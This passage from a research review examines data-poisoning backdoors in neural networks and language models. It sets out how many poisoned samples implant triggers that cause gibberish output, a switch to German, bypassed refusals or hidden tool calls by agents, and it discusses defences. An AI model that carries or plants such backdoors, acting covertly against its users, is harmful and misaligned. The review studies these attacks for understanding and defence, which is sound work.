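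This attacker controls the randomness behind the weights, which a data poisoner cannot do. Goldwasser and colleagues expect poisoning to be easier to detect, because some defences look for unusual directions of variation in the network's internal representations of the training data. They conclude that a backdoor planted through the data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, but they do not prove this. Some poisoned data set might still leave no trace that an efficient test could find.

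## Do the results hold in deep networks and language models?

Flynn and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiment showed that a prediction about trigger strength can carry over to a deep network, but it used a single poison fraction. Most of the formulas so far give the fraction of the training data that must be poisoned to implant a backdoor. If they are right, an attacker with a fixed trigger who needs 100 poisoned samples in a training set of 10,000 would need 10,000 in a set of a million. Language models allow a direct test of this, because larger models train on far more text. That extra text protects them only if a backdoor needs a fixed fraction of the data rather than a fixed number of samples.

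In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. This came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three random seeds per combination, this made 72 models.

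The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output (how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack.

The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The table shows how many documents the 13-billion-parameter model should need under three rules, given that the smallest model needs between 100 and 250.

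| Rule for the number of poisoned documents | Needed at 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| a fixed fraction of the data | 2,170–5,420 |
| grows as the square root of the data | 470–1,160 |
| constant | 100–250 |

Only the constant rule fits. However, the largest model also has 22 times as many parameters, and larger models may learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution. The runs on half and double the data avoid this problem by keeping the model size fixed. They rule out a fixed fraction, but they are too coarse to rule out a square-root rule, under which the required number would only double over this fourfold range.

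### Changing only the amount of clean data

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the fraction of poisoned data more widely, from 0.1% to 5%. They continued training a half-trained public model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, on data containing a different backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. After training on the same number of poisoned samples, runs had similar attack success rates, even though some had trained on up to 50 times as much data as others.

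The clearest test of the square-root rule comes from their fine-tuning of GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model, on the same German backdoor. The clean data were English questions with English answers, so they contradicted the attacker's rule. For training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. Under a square-root rule, the largest set would have required ten times as many poisoned samples as the smallest.

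A third experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The number of poisoned samples again mattered much more than the total number of samples, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000. But this design is less informative about dilution, because only the unrelated, harmless data grew as the total increased. For every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, the training set contained one without the trigger and with a refusal, so the attacker always controlled half of what corresponds to the source class in the toy model. The experiment shows that unrelated data hardly dilutes a backdoor. It also shows that the poisoned fraction alone cannot determine success, since adding poison helped even though its share of the harmful requests stayed at 50%.

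Souly and colleagues searched for simple formulas that fit their fine-tuning results and found that the number of poisoned samples needed grows slowly with dataset size n, roughly as log log n. By these formulas, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the number needed for an 80% success rate by about 11% for Llama and 17% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers caution that the form of these formulas depends heavily on which mathematical operations the search allows.

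Clean data also matters more when it comes before or after the poison than when the two are mixed. Implanting a backdoor in Llama at the end of fine-tuning took more poisoned samples if the model had first trained on 10,000 harmless samples instead of 1,000. When the poison came first, enough clean training afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The near-constant number of poisoned samples therefore applies to implanting a backdoor when the poison is spread through training, and is little guide to how long the backdoor lasts.

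### Why the theories give a fraction

Seddik and Seddik present their scaling laws as a mechanism consistent with these results, but under both laws a trigger of fixed strength needs a fixed poisoned fraction. If n_p stays fixed while the training set grows 22-fold, the trigger must be 4.7 times as strong under their linear law and 2.2 times as strong under their law for the squared unit. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size. Feature learning reduces how much the trigger must strengthen as the fraction shrinks, but it does not predict that a constant number of poisoned samples suffices with a fixed trigger.

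The theories that follow training over time come closer. In Li and Liu's network, the trigger takes a time T_v = n/(n_p σ0 α³) to learn, where time is the learning rate η multiplied by the number of steps. Training on batches of B samples for E passes through the data takes En/B steps. The network therefore has time to learn the trigger if ηEn/B exceeds T_v, which means

n_p > B / (ηE σ0 α³).

For a fixed number of passes over the data, the formula for learning time implies that the number of poisoned samples needed to implant the backdoor does not depend on the size of the training set. A larger set makes each poisoned sample rarer, but it also makes training longer, so the total gradient update toward the trigger stays the same.

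Noise along the trigger direction could undermine this argument. Over a whole pass, the random updates from clean samples add up in proportion to √n, which leads back to the square-root rule. But a phrase that never occurs in clean text has no such noise. Its s is zero, and its T is infinite in Seddik and Seddik's laws, so any poison fraction would be enough after unlimited training. The length of training is then the main limit, and it sets a required number of poisoned samples rather than a fraction. Neither paper derives this argument, but it is probably the best explanation of a near-constant count available from the two-layer models.

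The formula also predicts that the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20, a much smaller drop than the formula predicts.

### A fixed count in small image networks

Li and Liu published data relevant to the same question. They trained small networks to separate two classes, using training sets of 2,000 to 10,000 images and poisoning 1% to 10% of the whole set, in steps of one percentage point. At every size, they trained for 80 epochs on handwritten digits and 100 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the lowest fraction that produced a final success rate above 95%, converted to a number of images, for a patch in one corner (BadNets) and for patches in all four.

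| Training set | Digits, one corner | Digits, four corners | CIFAR-10, one corner | CIFAR-10, four corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | not reached with 200 | 120 | 80 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 160 | 120 | 120 | 80 |
| 6,000 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 120 |
| 8,000 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

If the threshold were a fixed fraction of the training set, every column would grow fivefold from top to bottom. The largest increase in the last three columns is from 80 to 180 images, a factor of 2.25, and it does not continue to the largest sets. For the digits with one patch, any threshold between 120 and 160 images would fit all the sets of 4,000 or more.

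However, the tested poison fractions are coarsely spaced. One percentage point is 20 images in the smallest set and 100 in the largest. In the last column, the two largest sets already succeed at the lowest fraction tested, so their true thresholds may be lower. The thresholds also vary by chance. Li and Liu report two runs of the digit experiment with 6,000 images and one patch. At a poison fraction of 3%, the success rate was 95.5% in one run and 94.1% in the other, which moves the threshold from 180 images to 240. These results are good evidence against a fixed fraction, but they cannot show whether the number of poisoned images needed stays constant or grows slowly with the size of the set.

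Li and Liu interpret the falling fraction as support for their theory. But their theorem requires pα² to be far above 1/K, and for a given trigger and data set, the fraction needed to meet this condition does not change with n. The condition is only sufficient, so the grid neither contradicts nor confirms the theorem.

Their formula for learning time matches the experiments better. It predicts that, at a fixed poison fraction, the network learns the trigger in the same number of steps regardless of training set size. With one patch on the digits and 10% poison, the success rate settled above 95% after 19, 13, 11 and 9 epochs for training sets of 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 images. By then the networks had processed 76,000, 78,000, 88,000 and 90,000 images, which is close to constant. Halving the poison fraction should double these totals, but it raised them by only 22% to 85%.

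The smallest set, with 2,000 images and 10% poison, is an exception. The network processed 160,000 images over the full run, about twice as many as the other sets required, but its final success rate was only 69%. A network that sees the same 200 poisoned images 80 times may memorise them one by one instead of learning the patch they share. The assumptions in Li and Liu's theory rule out this kind of memorisation.

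### Harder behaviours need more poison

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic, which ran the pretraining study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than current frontier models, and that the study does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to steal data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data, and whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a small simulation of such training, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers considerably weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo.

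Two studies from 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs depends heavily on the behaviour being implanted. The first, *SilentCall*, covers backdoors that make an AI agent call a software tool without the user's knowledge. It reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and counts a backdoor as installed if its success rate is at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000, and the poison fraction showed no steady relationship with the outcome. This supports the view that the count matters more than the fraction, although the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. The count needed was also more than ten times what the German backdoor needed in GPT-3.5-turbo.

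Clean data also kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger in these runs. If an attacker used more poisoned data than clean data, even a defender who didn't know the trigger could easily catch the model. In the ridge model of Clarke and colleagues, the contrast between clean and poisoned samples likewise keeps the backdoor conditional on the trigger.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also studies agents, but poisons the pretraining data. With 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus poisoned, a four-billion-parameter model carried out the attack in only 0.2% of cases directly after pretraining, even with 32 attempts at each. The figure rose to 22.5% after the model had learned to follow instructions, and was 20.0% after the last stage of training. If the 0.1% is a share of tokens, the corpus held about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents. The result comes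 from a single random seed. Such backdoors are also difficult to measure, since a model that cannot yet act as an agent cannot display the attacker's behaviour.

### What a two-layer model leaves out

In the toy model, the attacker adds αv to the input, and α is fixed. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, training can raise a trigger's effective strength in two ways. It can change the learned vectors that represent the trigger's tokens, and it can increase the attention they receive. Attention is the step in which each position in the text takes in information from other positions, with weights that depend on their content. Li and Liu's network comes closest to a transformer because it processes an input piece by piece, but it adds up all the pieces with equal weight.

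Tokens are also discrete, so a phrase is either present or absent, whereas an image can contain a faint version of a patch. This favours the attacker if the phrase is absent from clean text, as explained above. It also changes what it means for a backdoor to be specific to its trigger. A linear model with a weight on v would respond to any input that partly overlaps with v, but when Souly and colleagues tested phrases that looked similar to the trigger, the model did not respond to them in most settings.

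Language models usually train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. A weight that receives a gradient only from rare poisoned batches can therefore take a normal-sized step each time, even when the gradient is so small that plain gradient descent would barely move the weight. This should make rare poison more effective. It might also explain why Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned samples when they packed many into the same batch. Ten poisoned samples in one batch give a gradient up to ten times as large as one sample does, but Adam removes much of the difference. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data.

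The theories that solve for the final weights assume that training has converged, which may be roughly true when a network makes many passes over a small data set. Pretraining usually passes over most of its data only once, so it ends long before every sample has had its full effect, and a poisoned document may contribute to only one step. For pretraining, the formulas for learning time should therefore be more relevant than those for the final weights.

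The toy trigger is also the same direction in every input. In a language model, a trigger can be a writing style, a topic or a reference to a future event, and the model may have to combine information from a whole passage to recognise it. Clean text varies along such directions, so the argument that an unused direction has no noise would no longer apply. The attack is easiest, and the theory fits best, when the trigger is a fixed phrase.

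### Do language models have separate trigger features?

The two-layer analysis also predicts that poisoned samples recruit some hidden units, silence others, and leave many that respond to both the trigger and ordinary content. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, looked for comparable structure in three language models with seven to nine billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large list. These features are often easier to interpret than single neurons, because one neuron can take part in many unrelated computations.

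They compared a clean and a poisoned version of each model, on inputs with and without the trigger. In each case, they measured the margin, which is the model's raw score for the attacker's label minus its raw score for the correct one. In three dirty-label attacks on a news classifier, the trigger raised the margin by at most 0.7 in the clean model, and the poisoned weights raised it by at most 2.9 on inputs without the trigger. Together, the trigger and the poisoned weights raised it by 15 to 27, and at least 86.6% of that increase appeared only when both were present.

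Zeng and colleagues then took the 60 features that contributed most to the change and sorted them by when they were active. For each type, the table gives one example feature, its average activity, and the range of feature counts across three kinds of trigger.

| Feature type | Clean model, plain input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, plain input | Poisoned model, trigger | Count, dirty-label | Count, clean-label |
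|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 27–35 | 10–16 |
| suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 9–19 | 6–14 |
| mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 9–13 | 23–26 |
| weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 1–9 | 8–18 |

The first three types of feature correspond closely to units in the toy model. An interaction feature behaves like a unit that responds only to the trigger, and a suppressed feature behaves like a silenced unit. A mixed feature resembles the recruited unit that pointed along (9, 4) and also responded to the target class. Clean-label attacks relied more on mixed features, as one would expect if their poisoned samples mostly train units that already respond to the target class.

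So language models do have separate trigger features, but there are dozens of them and they do not act alone. Zeng and colleagues describe dirty-label backdoors as dominated by interaction features, although these made up a majority of the 60 features for only one of the three triggers. The number of trigger features may also depend on the autoencoder used to find them. The autoencoder for the news classifier came from Gemma Scope, a public collection made for ordinary Gemma models. If poisoning creates one new direction, an autoencoder not trained on the poisoned model might split that direction across several existing features.

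On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, how well a defence worked depended on the kind of attack. Two defences that look for a separable backdoor component cut the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to about 16%, but left clean-label attacks at around 90%. A defence that reshapes the model's internal representations cut the success rate of clean-label attacks to 31%, but left dirty-label attacks at 92%.

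To test whether features of this kind cause the backdoor, Zeng and colleagues reset suspicious ones to the values they would have in a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. The attack success rate fell to at most 15.4% in every setting, with little loss of clean accuracy. This is fairly strong evidence that a limited set of features causes the backdoor, but weaker evidence for the four types, because they chose the features to reset using a different method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. All the attacks were also on classification-style tasks, which are much closer to the toy model than an agent's open-ended behaviour is.
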